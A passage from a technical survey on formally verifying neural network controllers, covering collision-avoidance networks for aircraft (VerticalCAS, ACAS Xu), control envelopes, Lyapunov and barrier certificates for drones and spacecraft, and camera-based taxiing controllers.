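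The nine advisories are "clear of conflict", "do not climb", "do not descend" and six orders to climb or descend at a minimum rate. The system has a separate network for each possible previous advisory, each with five layers of 20 ReLUs. Once a second, the network for the previous advisory scores all nine advisories, and the system issues the one with the highest score.

The pilot has some freedom in how to respond. After "clear of conflict" the acceleration can be −g/8, 0 or g/8, where g is 32.2 ft/s². After an ordinary advisory it can be g/4, 7g/24 or g/3 in the required direction, and after a "strengthen" advisory it must be g/3. If the advisory has not changed and the aircraft already complies with it, the acceleration is zero. With acceleration a, the state one second later is

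h⁺ = h − v − a/2, v⁺ = v + a, τ⁺ = τ − 1.

A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. In the benchmark, the own aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and is descending towards it, τ is 25, and the previous advisory is "clear of conflict". The aircraft must be more than 100 feet apart vertically after each of the next ten seconds, whatever accelerations the pilot chooses.

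The ARCH-COMP tools checked two simplified pilots instead of every choice. One pilot always picks the middle acceleration, and the other always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. Sasaki and colleagues report the following verdicts.

| Initial climb rate (ft/s) | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | proved | proved |
| −22.5 | proved | false |
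| −25.5 | false | false |
| −28.5 | false | false |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight cases. JuliaReach ran only the middle response and got the same four verdicts.

The difference at −22.5 follows from the update equations. Suppose the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder and the network keeps advising the pilot to stop descending. With the middle acceleration, the aircraft is 111.2, 102.8 and 103.8 feet above the intruder after one, two and three seconds, and then climbs away. With the gentlest allowed acceleration, the heights are 110.5, 100.1 and 97.7 feet, which violates the requirement, and a proof covering only the middle acceleration would not have revealed this.

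At −25.5 feet per second, even the strongest allowed pull-up from 129 feet leaves the aircraft only 99.5 feet above the intruder after two seconds. No network could satisfy the specification from that state, so the "false" verdicts at the two fastest descent rates don't show that the network is bad.

Even the worst-response test is weaker than the full specification. A pilot who chooses one of three accelerations each second could follow 3^10 = 59,049 different sequences in ten seconds. The acceleration that brings the aircraft closest now may not be the most dangerous, because another could lead to a state where the network issues a worse advisory. A violation under one response is enough to refute the full specification, so it is false at three of the four rates. The two tests do not settle it at −19.5, because a proof under one response does not cover the others.

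The benchmark also stops after ten seconds, when τ is 15 and the aircraft are still horizontally separated. A "proved" verdict therefore does not cover the last 15 seconds, and a "false" verdict means that the aircraft comes too close to the intruder's altitude when there may still be time to avoid a collision.

### Following every encounter forwards

Julian and Kochenderfer, who designed VerticalCAS, had already analysed the whole countdown in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019). They assumed that the intruder flies level and divided the state space into 3.65 million cells, covering altitude differences of up to 3,000 feet and climb or descent rates of up to 2,500 feet per minute. For each cell, they used Reluplex to find every advisory that the network could issue within it. This took 32.8 million queries and 175 CPU-hours.

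They then started with every cell at τ = 40 whose previous advisory was "clear of conflict". At each step they computed the altitudes and climb rates that the aircraft could reach under any possible advisory and any acceleration in the allowed range, and marked every cell that overlapped the result. This method, forward reachability on a fixed grid, over-approximates the reachable states because it treats an aircraft that reaches part of a cell as if it could be anywhere in the cell.

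When τ reached zero, no marked cell overlapped the near-collision zone. This proves that the system is safe for the whole 40 seconds, assuming, among other things, that the pilot responds at once. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed accelerations of up to g/2, some marked cells overlapped the zone and the proof failed.

The proof also failed when the pilot could take up to three seconds to respond, for a reason that checking advisories one at a time would not reveal. Suppose the own aircraft is slightly below the intruder and still climbing when the system advises a descent. Before the pilot responds, the aircraft climbs above the intruder. The system then reasonably reverses its advice and orders a climb, just as the pilot begins to descend. This cycle can repeat until the aircraft collide. Allowing at most one reversal of direction was enough to restore the proof.

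### Working backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran tried to prove that the 45 ACAS Xu networks prevent near collisions over their full range of speeds. They searched backwards from near collisions for encounters that could lead to them.

The vertical equations above illustrate a backward step. Suppose an aircraft is level with the intruder and climbing at 10 ft/s, and its last advisory caused an upward acceleration of 8 ft/s². One second earlier, its climb rate was 2 ft/s and the intruder was 6 feet above it. The verifier runs the network on that earlier state. If the network issues a different advisory, this history is impossible and the search drops it. Otherwise the search goes back another second. The ACAS Xu version does the same with horizontal positions and turns. It also has to try all five possibilities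 for the advisory before the last one, because that advisory determines which network was running.

Bak and Tran quantise the state by rounding positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network receives them, because the verifier cannot run the network on every point in a set of earlier states. All states in a grid cell then get the same advisory, so one run of the network is enough for the whole cell. The verifier does not need to analyse individual ReLUs, so the method works for a network of any size or type. The rounding affects only the network's inputs, and the verifier still models the aircraft's motion exactly. With a constant turn rate, that motion follows linear equations that the verifier can run in reverse.

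The search from a near collision ends when no possible earlier states remain or when it reaches a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. In the second case, the verifier replays the encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the replay also produces a near collision, the counterexample is genuine; otherwise, the verifier makes the grid finer and tries again. Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually either verifies that the rounded system is safe or finds a near collision in the original one.

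They began with a grid of 500 feet, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, which divides the possible near collisions into 1,267,200 parts. The search usually found a genuine counterexample in less than a minute. Four of the encounters show different kinds of failure:

- **Too late.** An intruder at 1,113 ft/s approaches an aircraft flying at 140 ft/s. The system orders a right turn as soon as the intruder is in range and keeps ordering right turns, but the intruder still passes within 309 feet. Every advisory looks reasonable, and a longer range might have prevented the near collision.
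- **Into danger.** A fast intruder approaches from behind an aircraft that has already cleared its path. The system turns the aircraft back, and they pass within 254 feet of each other. From the starting positions and speeds, they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if neither had turned.
- **At high speed.** An aircraft flying at 964 ft/s keeps turning right and is 498.5 feet from the intruder when they lose vertical separation, just inside the 500-foot limit.
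- **A jump in the input.** In an encounter lasting 159 seconds, the system switches from a weak left to a strong right turn shortly before the near collision. At that moment the intruder's direction passes from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network receives very different numbers, which Bak and Tran consider the likely cause.

Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulations of encounters at the same altitude, and an average of 17 in every 1.5 million ended in a near collision. They ran another 150 million with a difference in vertical speed, and the average was only 0.07 near collisions per 1.5 million. In this second group, no aircraft that had a near collision was flying faster than 343 ft/s, far below the 964 ft/s in the example found by the backward search.

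The method can also produce proofs. It proved the rounded system safe with a finer grid and the own aircraft's speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. The proof required 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. It applies to the original networks only if the aircraft rounds its measurements in the same way. A designer could choose to do this, but it would reduce performance somewhat.

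A more serious limitation is that the method checks for near collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 ft/s each could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in about 0.4 seconds, between two checks. Bak and Tran note that existing techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

They also compared their method with the forward grid method on HorizontalCAS, a simpler system related to ACAS Xu that Julian and Kochenderfer designed. With both aircraft at fixed speeds, the forward analysis took 227 CPU-hours and used 74 million cells. The backward method analysed the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same speeds in 61 seconds of elapsed time, or at most about two CPU-hours. However, it assumes that the intruder flies straight and that the own aircraft turns at exactly the advised rate, whereas Julian and Kochenderfer allow a range of turn rates for both aircraft.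 The forward analysis therefore needs some of its extra computing time to prove a stronger result.

### From a control envelope to unlimited time

Both methods follow an encounter step by step. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, instead prove that a set of rules, called a control envelope, is safe for all time and then check that the network always satisfies it. The envelope specifies the acceptable commands for each state, usually several.

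For example, a car approaching another car with gap p, closing speed w and strongest braking B needs a distance of w²/(2B) to stop closing in. An envelope can allow a command only if, after the car has followed it for one control period, the remaining gap is still long enough for an emergency stop. At w = 20 m/s and B = 8 m/s², the stopping distance is 25 metres. With a control period of 0.1 seconds, the car closes another 2 metres if it holds its speed, so the envelope allows it to hold its speed only when the gap is more than 27 metres, but always allows full braking.

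The condition p ≥ w²/(2B), together with p > 0, is an invariant. If it holds at the start of a control period and the command is in the envelope, it still holds at the end. By induction it holds forever, and the cars never collide. The next section covers other proofs for all time, which use a similar argument.

Differential dynamic logic makes such arguments precise. Its programs can combine assignments, choices, loops and differential equations, and the formula [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every possible run of program α. For the car, ψ is p > 0, and α is a loop that chooses any command in the envelope and then lets the cars move for at most one control period. A person guides the proof in the interactive theorem prover KeYmaera X, which checks each step. The loop can repeat any number of times, so the result holds for encounters of any length.

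The remaining step is to verify that the network's command is in the envelope for every state that satisfies the invariant. This is an open-loop property of the network, but unlike the ten ACAS Xu properties, it comes from a proof about the physical system, so verifying it proves the closed loop safe.

Envelopes usually combine many conditions with "and" and "or", and those conditions contain squares and products of variables. Most network verifiers cannot handle such formulas. Teuber and colleagues' tool, N³V, replaces curved boundaries with straight segments and divides the problem into linear queries for the verifier nnenum. Some counterexamples may exist only because of the straight segments. Within the region around each counterexample, the ReLU network is a single linear function, so an exact solver can check the original curved conditions with only the network's few inputs as unknowns.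 This makes the method sound and complete. By dividing the problem carefully, N³V reduced one VerticalCAS problem from up to 39 trillion logically possible combinations of conditions to about 19,000 queries.

For VerticalCAS, Teuber and colleagues used an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had already proved safe. The networks each have six layers of 45 ReLUs, more than twice as many ReLUs as the networks in ARCH-COMP. The analysis covers every altitude difference up to 8,000 feet, climb rates up to 100 ft/s in either direction and values of τ from 6 to 40 seconds, with the intruder in level flight.

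| Previous advisory | Verdict | Time (hours) | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
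| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

A command outside the envelope does not always cause a collision, but Teuber and colleagues give a specific near collision for each of the six unsafe networks. In one, the system tells the pilot to climb and then orders a descent, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact solver, since the straight-line approximation alone produced false counterexamples.

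The two "safe" verdicts do not prove that whole encounters are safe. If the "do not climb" network outputs a descent advisory, one of the unsafe networks takes over a second later. The analysis also ignores "clear of conflict" advisories, so it does not check whether the system fails to warn the pilot. When the intruder was climbing or descending, a partial search found near collisions even for the two networks in the first rows.

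These results do not contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof, which covers smaller networks and encounters that begin with "clear of conflict" 40 seconds ahead. Teuber and colleagues consider every state in the envelope's invariant, including combinations of state and previous advisory that such an encounter might never produce. Their test is therefore stricter, and the number of counterexample regions does not measure how often the system would fail.

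The same method exposed a failure in a network that steers a Zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind. The network flew 30,000 time steps in testing without a crash, but N³V found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of its input space. These commands are dangerous only after particular sequences of gusts, which the simulator's random wind almost never produced.

Counterexamples can also help repair a network. A cruise controller with 256 ReLUs gave unsafe commands for about 3% of its inputs. Teuber and colleagues retrained it twice, starting about 13% of the training runs in the unsafe regions. N³V then proved in 124 seconds that the new network was safe for a trip of any length, except at very small distances, where an emergency brake could take over.

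This approach needs an envelope and an invariant, which often take an expert to write. Researchers are trying to automate this work with differential game logic, an extension that treats control as a game against the environment. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (2025) generates control policies for such games, so that a controller can allow for disturbances that work against it. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) applies language models to proofs and synthesis in the same logic. Any mistakes a language model makes need not undermine the result if a theorem prover checks the finished proof.

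### Research prototypes and certified systems

None of these networks flies on a certified aircraft. The ACAS Xu networks are an early prototype, and Julian and Kochenderfer describe VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS as notional examples. The version of ACAS X for large aircraft is an international standard, and its logic uses numeric tables. A network can also differ from the table it replaces. A later version of VerticalCAS reduced a 1.22-gigabyte table to 103 kilobytes but matched the table's advisory only 94.9% of the time. A near collision caused by a network is therefore not evidence that the certified table has the same fault.

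The encounter models are also unrealistic, which weakens the proofs much more than the counterexamples. Bak and Tran assume perfect sensors, immediate compliance and an intruder that flies straight. A system that fails under these favourable conditions also fails any broader specification that includes them. But a proof under these conditions gives little assurance when the pilot responds late or the intruder turns, as the VerticalCAS results with pilot delay show.

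Formal analysis has also found problems outside neural networks. According to Teuber and colleagues, the work that produced the VerticalCAS envelope showed that the original proposal for ACAS X was unsafe. The method can therefore test the design of a real system if its developers make the logic available.

It is harder to decide what standard a collision avoidance system should meet. No system can guarantee safety against a faster aircraft that is trying to hit it, and developers usually estimate how much a system reduces the risk of collision across many simulated encounters. By this measure, a system that prevents many collisions and causes a few could still be worth using. But an average can hide encounters in which the system creates the danger, as when Bak and Tran found an aircraft turning back into an intruder's path. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), which discusses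 the path to regulatory acceptance, cites both statistical estimates of collision risk and formal proofs about ACAS X.

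## Stability and safety for all time proved with certificates

Like a control envelope, a certificate proves safety or stability for all time, but it uses a single function of the state, which can be a trained neural network. If the function changes in the right direction over one control period from every state in a region, the closed loop is stable or safe forever. The verifier never follows a trajectory, so errors cannot build up from one period to the next as they do in reachable sets.

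### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

An equilibrium x* is a state in which the closed loop stays put, such as a hover for a drone. Suppose the loop moves in discrete steps from x to x⁺, and no step from a region S around x* leaves S. A Lyapunov function V, named after Aleksandr Lyapunov, whose work on stability appeared in 1892, must satisfy three conditions in S:

- V(x*) = 0
- V(x) > 0 at every other state
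- V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), for some fixed κ between 0 and 1

V decreases by at least a fraction κ at every step, so after t steps at most (1 − κ)^t of its initial value is left, and the state converges to x*. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the loop converges to x*. S is a part of that region for which convergence has been proved.

The one-variable loop from the section on reachable sets, x⁺ = 0.5x, has the Lyapunov function V(x) = |x|. Since V(x⁺) = 0.5V(x), the third condition holds with κ = 0.5, and every trajectory converges to zero.

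A barrier certificate proves safety instead of convergence. It is a function h that is positive at every allowed starting state, zero or negative at every unsafe state, and never goes from positive to non-positive in one step. For the halving loop, 0.5x is positive whenever x is, so h(x) = x proves that a positive state never reaches zero, which a step-by-step search cannot prove.

For a plant that moves continuously, the one-step condition becomes a condition on the rate of change. Li and colleagues write it as

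∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x), for some α > 0,

where π is the controller, f gives the plant's motion and the left-hand side is the rate at which h changes. The function may fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. After time t it is still at least e^(−αt) times its starting value, so it never gets there.

A barrier certificate proves that the system stays safe, but not that it reaches a goal, so even a car that never moves can satisfy one. A Lyapunov function V can prove both stability and safety. Trajectories that start with V below some level ρ stay below it, so if no unsafe state has V < ρ, those trajectories are safe as well as stable.

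### Joining controller, plant and certificate

To check the third Lyapunov condition, an engineer combines the parts into one large network. The state x enters the controller, which computes u. A model of the plant takes x and u and computes x⁺. Two copies of V then evaluate x and x⁺, and the output is

F(x) = V(x⁺) − (1 − κ)V(x).

The verifier has to show that F(x) ≤ 0 throughout a region, which is an ordinary open-loop question. The halving loop consists entirely of ReLUs and sums: u = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), x⁺ = x − 0.5u and V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). According to Li and colleagues, switching from a Lyapunov condition to another property in α,β-CROWN usually means changing a few lines of code.

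The region causes some trouble. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN accept boxes, but convergence usually holds only in a curved set where V < ρ. Earlier researchers checked the condition on a whole box B and then took the largest set V < ρ that fits inside it. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, check a weaker condition for every x in B:

V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ lies in B.

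States with V ≥ ρ pass automatically. From any other state in B, the next state is also in B and has a lower V, so V stays below ρ. The set of states in B with V < ρ is therefore invariant, and every trajectory that starts there converges.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the gain with a point in the plane that moves a tenth of the way towards the origin at each step. Let B be the square from −1 to 1 in both directions and V the squared distance from the origin. The new condition certifies the whole square, while the old condition certifies only the circle inscribed in it, which covers 79% of the area. The loss grows with dimension, since a ball in six dimensions fills only 8% of the box around it. The old condition also requires V to fall in places from which the system may never converge. When Yang and colleagues tried it on a quadrotor, they could always find violations during training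 and so never had a controller to verify.

### Near the equilibrium

At the equilibrium itself F is exactly zero. The condition has no slack there, and the slightest over-approximation makes it fail.

Suppose a verifier uses intervals to prove V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) for the halving loop on a box from p to q, with p positive. The largest possible V(x⁺) is 0.5q and the smallest V(x) is p, so the proof succeeds only if q ≤ 2p. The boxes [1/2, 1], [1/4, 1/2], [1/8, 1/4] and so on all pass, and the first ten reach below 0.001. But no finite number of these boxes reaches zero, and a box [0, q] fails for every q > 0.

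Linear bounds solve this case if the verifier splits at zero, because F is linear on each side. Yang and colleagues modified α,β-CROWN to favour splits at the equilibrium. But with V(x) = x², even splitting there fails if the verifier bounds the squares in V(x⁺) and V(x) separately, because each bound has an error and the true margin shrinks to zero at the equilibrium.

Engineers therefore often allow a small tolerance. In an example by Li and colleagues, κ is 0.1 and the verifier only has to show that F is below 0.000001. This gives V(x⁺) < 0.9V(x) + 0.000001, so V eventually settles at or below about 0.00001 but need not reach zero. For continuous-time plants, they leave out a small set around the equilibrium and prove that every trajectory enters it in finite time and stays there, which for most machines is as good as convergence.

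It is also easy to define the excluded set incorrectly. In 2023 Junlin Wu and colleagues reported a verified controller for a planar vertical-takeoff aircraft with six state variables. Their region was meant to exclude states with every coordinate below 0.1 in absolute value, but Yang and colleagues found that the code excluded states with *any* coordinate below 0.1. In a six-dimensional box from −1 to 1, this mistake excludes 47% of the volume instead of the intended millionth. After Wu's team corrected the code, Yang and colleagues could not get the training to succeed.

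### Learning from counterexamples

All this assumes that somebody has found a certificate. For linear systems there are formulas, but for a neural controller and a non-linear plant the usual approach is a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

1. A learner proposes a certificate, and often a controller with it.
2. A verifier or a search looks for states that violate the conditions.
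3. If it finds any, they join the training data, and the learner adjusts its proposal.
4. If the verifier proves that there are none, the loop ends.

The loop x⁺ = −0.9x overshoots zero at every step. Suppose its certificate is V(x) = a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x), where a and b are learned. If the first proposal is a = 2 and b = 1, the verifier can return x = −1 as a counterexample, because V rises from 1 there to 1.8 at the next state, 0.9. Training on this counterexample lowers a or raises b. If training goes too far and proposes a = 1 and b = 2, the verifier returns x = 1, where V again rises from 1 to 1.8. The proposal a = b = 1 satisfies the condition everywhere.

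In 2019, Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao trained neural controllers in such a loop, using an SMT solver to find counterexamples and produce the final proof. The usual solver is dReal, which handles functions such as sines but works to a tolerance δ. It either proves that the constraints have no solution or returns a point that satisfies them to within δ. Near an equilibrium, such a point may not be a real violation, which is another reason to leave that area out.

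Zhou, Quartz and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, extended the idea to plants whose equations are not known in advance. A network with 100 to 200 hidden neurons learned the plant's motion, and another with six served as the Lyapunov function. dReal's tolerance was 0.01. Yang and colleagues report that this work handled only systems with two state variables and that the 2019 method also had difficulty with more than two.

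Mixed-integer programming got further but requires every part of the system, including the plant, to be piecewise linear. Bound propagation avoids this restriction and is faster on the harder problems. Yang and colleagues compared the two on the same trained models. Their bound-propagation verifier was slower on a pendulum (11.3 seconds against 7.8), mostly because of its start-up time, but faster on a cart-pole (129 seconds against 448).

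Yang and colleagues also took the verifier out of the training loop and instead searched for counterexamples by gradient ascent. The search starts from many random states and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that increases the violation. A graphics processor can do this for a large batch of states at once. The search may miss violations, which is acceptable as long as a sound verifier checks the finished certificate. The training also rewards a large region where V < ρ, because otherwise the learner could satisfy the condition trivially by making V so high that almost no state falls in the region.

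### Certified training with branch and bound

A controller can be hard to verify even when a search finds no counterexamples. The search checks individual states, while the verifier bounds F over boxes, and these bounds may be loose even where F is well below zero. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains on the verifier's bounds, using a method called CT-BaB.

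The training data are boxes that together cover the whole region of interest. For each box, bound propagation computes the worst violation that it cannot rule out. This value varies smoothly enough with the weights of the controller and the Lyapunov function that ordinary gradient training can reduce it. In effect, training makes the networks easier for this kind of verifier to bound.

CT-BaB runs branch and bound inside the training loop, starting with a coarse grid of boxes and splitting them where needed. A single bound over the whole region would be far too loose to learn from, and a uniformly fine grid would waste computation on easy parts. After each pass through the data, CT-BaB halves every box that still fails verification, along whichever dimension gives the two halves the lowest total loss. Training also includes a search for actual counterexamples, which is given a small weight.

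After training, α,β-CROWN does the formal verification and can start from the boxes that the training has already cut.

### The two-dimensional quadrotor

The hardest test of these methods is a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Its six state variables are its two coordinates, its tilt angle and their rates of change. Two rotors push along the drone's axis. Their combined thrust lifts the drone, or moves it sideways when it tilts, and a difference between their thrusts turns it. The controller must bring the drone to a hover, and Shi and colleagues' version limits each rotor's thrust to 1.25 times the drone's weight. The network has only eight neurons in each hidden layer, and V is a quadratic function that is positive by construction.

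In a harder version, the drone has to hold a constant height using a lidar, which measures distances to the ground along several rays. A second network, called an observer, estimates the state from these readings. The proof must then cover eight variables: height, tilt, their rates, and the estimation error in each of these four.

The table compares CT-BaB with the counterexample-trained controllers of Yang and colleagues. Region sizes are volumes in the units of the state variables, so only sizes in the same row can be compared.

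| System | Variables | Region, Yang | Time, Yang | Region, CT-BaB | Time, CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 187.2 | 25 s | 457.9 | 2.2 s |
| Path tracking, small torque | 2 | 10.5 | 34 s | 14.0 | 3.6 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | – | – | 1.35 | 2.7 s |
| Quadrotor, full state | 6 | 3.29 | 1.1 h | 54.39 | 49 s |
| Quadrotor, lidar | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.9 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.8 h |

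Shi and colleagues describe the last two regions as 16 and 164 times larger than before. These factors compare volumes, and the increase in width is much smaller. The first region, in six dimensions, is about 1.6 times as wide in each direction, and the second, in eight dimensions, is about 1.9 times as wide. For the full-state quadrotor, CT-BaB also used a box that allows tilts of up to 180 degrees, while Yang and colleagues' box stopped at 90, which may account for some of the difference.

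The certified full-state region fills only about 1% of its box, and the certified lidar region about 0.1%. A controller may still work from starting states outside its certified region, but the proof does not cover them. When Yang and colleagues simulated their lidar drone from states all over the box, it reached the right height from most of them.

The verification times leave out training, where CT-BaB is slower. Training the controller for the full-state quadrotor took 1.5 hours, compared with 8 minutes for the older method, which made CT-BaB slower overall (1.51 hours against 1.24). On the lidar version, the total fell from 9.0 hours to 2.8. Much of the saving came from reusing the training boxes. Without them, verification took 144 seconds instead of 49 for the full-state quadrotor and had not finished after 12 hours for the lidar version. Li and colleagues, two of whom also worked on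 the CT-BaB paper, report a smaller gain for the quadrotor, saying that certified training makes it five times faster to verify.

A certificate applies however long the system runs, whereas a reachability tool has to analyse the network at every time step. The drone's model advances in steps of 0.01 seconds, so a reachability tool would need 500 analyses to cover five seconds of flight. Most tools fail to verify the ARCH-COMP cart-pole over its 500 control periods, while CT-BaB verifies its own cart-pole for all time in under three seconds. The tasks differ, though, because the ARCH-COMP specification also sets a deadline and a very tight target.

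The dimension of the system limits which certificates can be proved. α,β-CROWN examined 12 boxes to finish the proof for one two-variable pendulum, 154 million for the full-state quadrotor, and 2.7 billion for the lidar version. Nobody has reported a certificate of this kind for the 12-variable quadrotor that CORA verified over five seconds. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method has been tried only on low-dimensional systems and that verification may still fail after training. More training may help, but a failure does not show whether the controller is unstable or the certificate was badly chosen.

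### Certificates as competition benchmarks

VNN-COMP has benchmarks for both kinds of certificate. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes the first benchmark for Lyapunov functions, which used the quadrotor controllers of Yang and colleagues and built the drone's equations into the network. The benchmark's 2026 successor, lsnc_relu, has 80 instances and uses a controller and Lyapunov function trained with CT-BaB. It replaces the drone's equations with a small ReLU network that approximates them, so the combined network contains no sines or other functions that some verifiers don't support.

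Ladner and colleagues explain that each instance of lsnc_relu concerns a randomly chosen ring, the states with V between two levels c1 and c2. The ring leaves out the equilibrium, where the margin vanishes. A full proof of stability needs rings that together cover everything from the outer edge of the region to a small set around the equilibrium, so verifying one ring is not enough.

The other benchmark, cersyve, concerns safety and contains nine control tasks, both linear and nonlinear, with two to six state variables. The verifier must prove two inequalities over the whole bounded state space. The first means that every state the certificate accepts satisfies the safety constraint, and the second that the system never leaves the accepted set. Together they are the discrete-time barrier conditions. Each task has two versions of the certificate, one from initial training and one after fine-tuning.

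α,β-CROWN entered both benchmarks. Its developers also proposed lsnc_relu and helped to create CT-BaB, which trains networks to suit the bounds that α,β-CROWN computes. Success on lsnc_relu is therefore better evidence about the combination of training and verifier than about the verifier alone. Researchers from Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon University proposed cersyve, which makes it a more independent test.

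### When the plant model is wrong

A proof for lsnc_relu applies only to a drone that moves exactly as the ReLU network predicts. The proofs in the earlier *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) have the same limitation. Dai, Landry and colleagues trained a network to approximate a quadrotor's equations because their mixed-integer solver needed a piecewise-linear plant. In 10,000 simulations with the original equations, their controller stabilised more starting states than a linear-quadratic regulator did, which is reassuring but does not prove stability under those equations.

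The halving loop shows what an error in the model does to a certificate. Suppose the true plant moves to 0.5x + w, where w is an unknown error of at most 0.1 in size. Then

|x⁺| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.1,

so V still falls whenever |x| is more than 0.2, but closer to zero it may rise. The state need not converge to zero. It does end up within about 0.2 of it, and if it starts within 0.2, it stays there.

Li and colleagues give a general version of this argument. If the disturbance can add at most ν to V in one step, and the rest of the step reduces V by at least a fraction κ, then the set V ≤ ρ remains invariant as long as ν/κ ≤ ρ and no step leaves the box. In the example, ν/κ = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The verifier treats the disturbance as an extra input with its own range, so each component adds a dimension to the problem. The proof also needs a reliable bound on the disturbance, which has to come from measurements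 or knowledge of the machine.

Time steps are another simplification. The equations in these studies describe continuous motion, but the verified models advance in steps of 0.01 or 0.05 seconds using an approximate formula. A proof about these models does not cover the motion between steps or the error in the formula. The continuous-time conditions avoid this problem, but they require bounds on the gradient of V, and Li and colleagues must also require that trajectories at the edge of the box point inwards.

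### Docking a spacecraft

A docking spacecraft must reach its target without breaking any limits on the way. A combined certificate can express both requirements, which neither kind described so far quite does. Let V be at most β at every allowed starting state and above β at every unsafe state. If V falls by at least ε in each step from any state outside the target region with V ≤ β, the spacecraft can never enter an unsafe state, because V would have to rise. If V is also at least some value α everywhere outside the target, the spacecraft must arrive within about (β − α)/ε steps. For example, with β = 10, α = 0 and ε = 0.05, it arrives within about 200 steps.

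*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024), by Udayan Mandal, Guy Amir and colleagues, applies this idea to a spacecraft controller trained by reinforcement learning. The certificates are also neural networks. A single certificate for the whole manoeuvre is hard to learn and harder to verify, so they used a sequence of certificates for successive parts of it. Each part must end where the next certificate applies. They used a neural-network verifier to prove that the controller reaches its goal and avoids unsafe behaviour.

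The docking benchmark in ARCH-COMP, which no tool has proved as stated, requires only that the spacecraft obey a speed limit for 40 seconds, starting about 99 to 150 metres from its target. At the speeds the limit allows, the spacecraft covers no more than about 20 metres in that time, so it does not dock within the benchmark. A certificate covers the manoeuvre through to arrival, but its designers can train the controller and the certificate with verification in mind, whereas tools in ARCH-COMP must use the controller and starting set as given.

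## A taxiing aircraft and a racing car that steer by camera and laser scanner

Most controllers in the earlier sections receive the state as a few numbers, but a controller that steers by camera receives an image. The verifier therefore needs a set containing every image the camera could take from a given set of positions. Those images depend on the light, the weather and whatever else is in view, and no exact formula describes them. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of requiring a network to respond correctly to all images of a car five metres ahead, a set that nobody can define precisely.

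A toy camera with two pixels shows what such a set must capture. The camera views a bright line one pixel wide. When the line has moved a fraction s of a pixel to the right, the left pixel has brightness 1 − s and the right pixel s. Each pixel can take any value from 0 to 1, but the two always add up to 1. A box around the pixel values would also include an all-black and an all-white image, which this camera cannot produce. The set must therefore relate each pixel's value to the state, while allowing for changes that the state does not determine. If clouds can dim the line by up to a fifth, the pixels become z(1 − s) and zs, with z between 0.8 and 1.

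### The taxiing aircraft

The standard test case is a light aircraft that taxis down a runway at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. Its state is its distance p from the centreline, in metres, and its heading error θ. A neural network estimates both from the image, and the steering angle in degrees is

φ = −0.74 × (estimated p) − 0.44 × (estimated θ).

If the aircraft is 5 metres off-centre and parallel to the line, and the estimates are right, it steers back at 3.7 degrees. The plant obeys

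dp/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = (v/L) tan φ,

where v is the speed and L, the distance between the front and back wheels, is 5 metres. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline and should converge towards it.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with a second neural network, the generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN). (Guy Katz, the first author of *Reluplex*, is a different person.) The generator produces images and is trained against a discriminator, a network that learns to tell them from the training images. Its inputs are p, θ and two latent variables, numbers that represent image details the state doesn't determine, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

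The training data were 10,000 images from a flight simulator, each reduced to 8 × 16 grey pixels. Joining the generator to the controller gives one network with four inputs instead of 128, and an ordinary verifier can bound its output.

Most verifiers could not handle the original convolutional generator, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller ReLU network to imitate it. They also tried training the small network directly against the discriminator, but it learned to produce only images of the gaps between the runway's dashes. A proof based on that generator would not have covered images with a dash in view.

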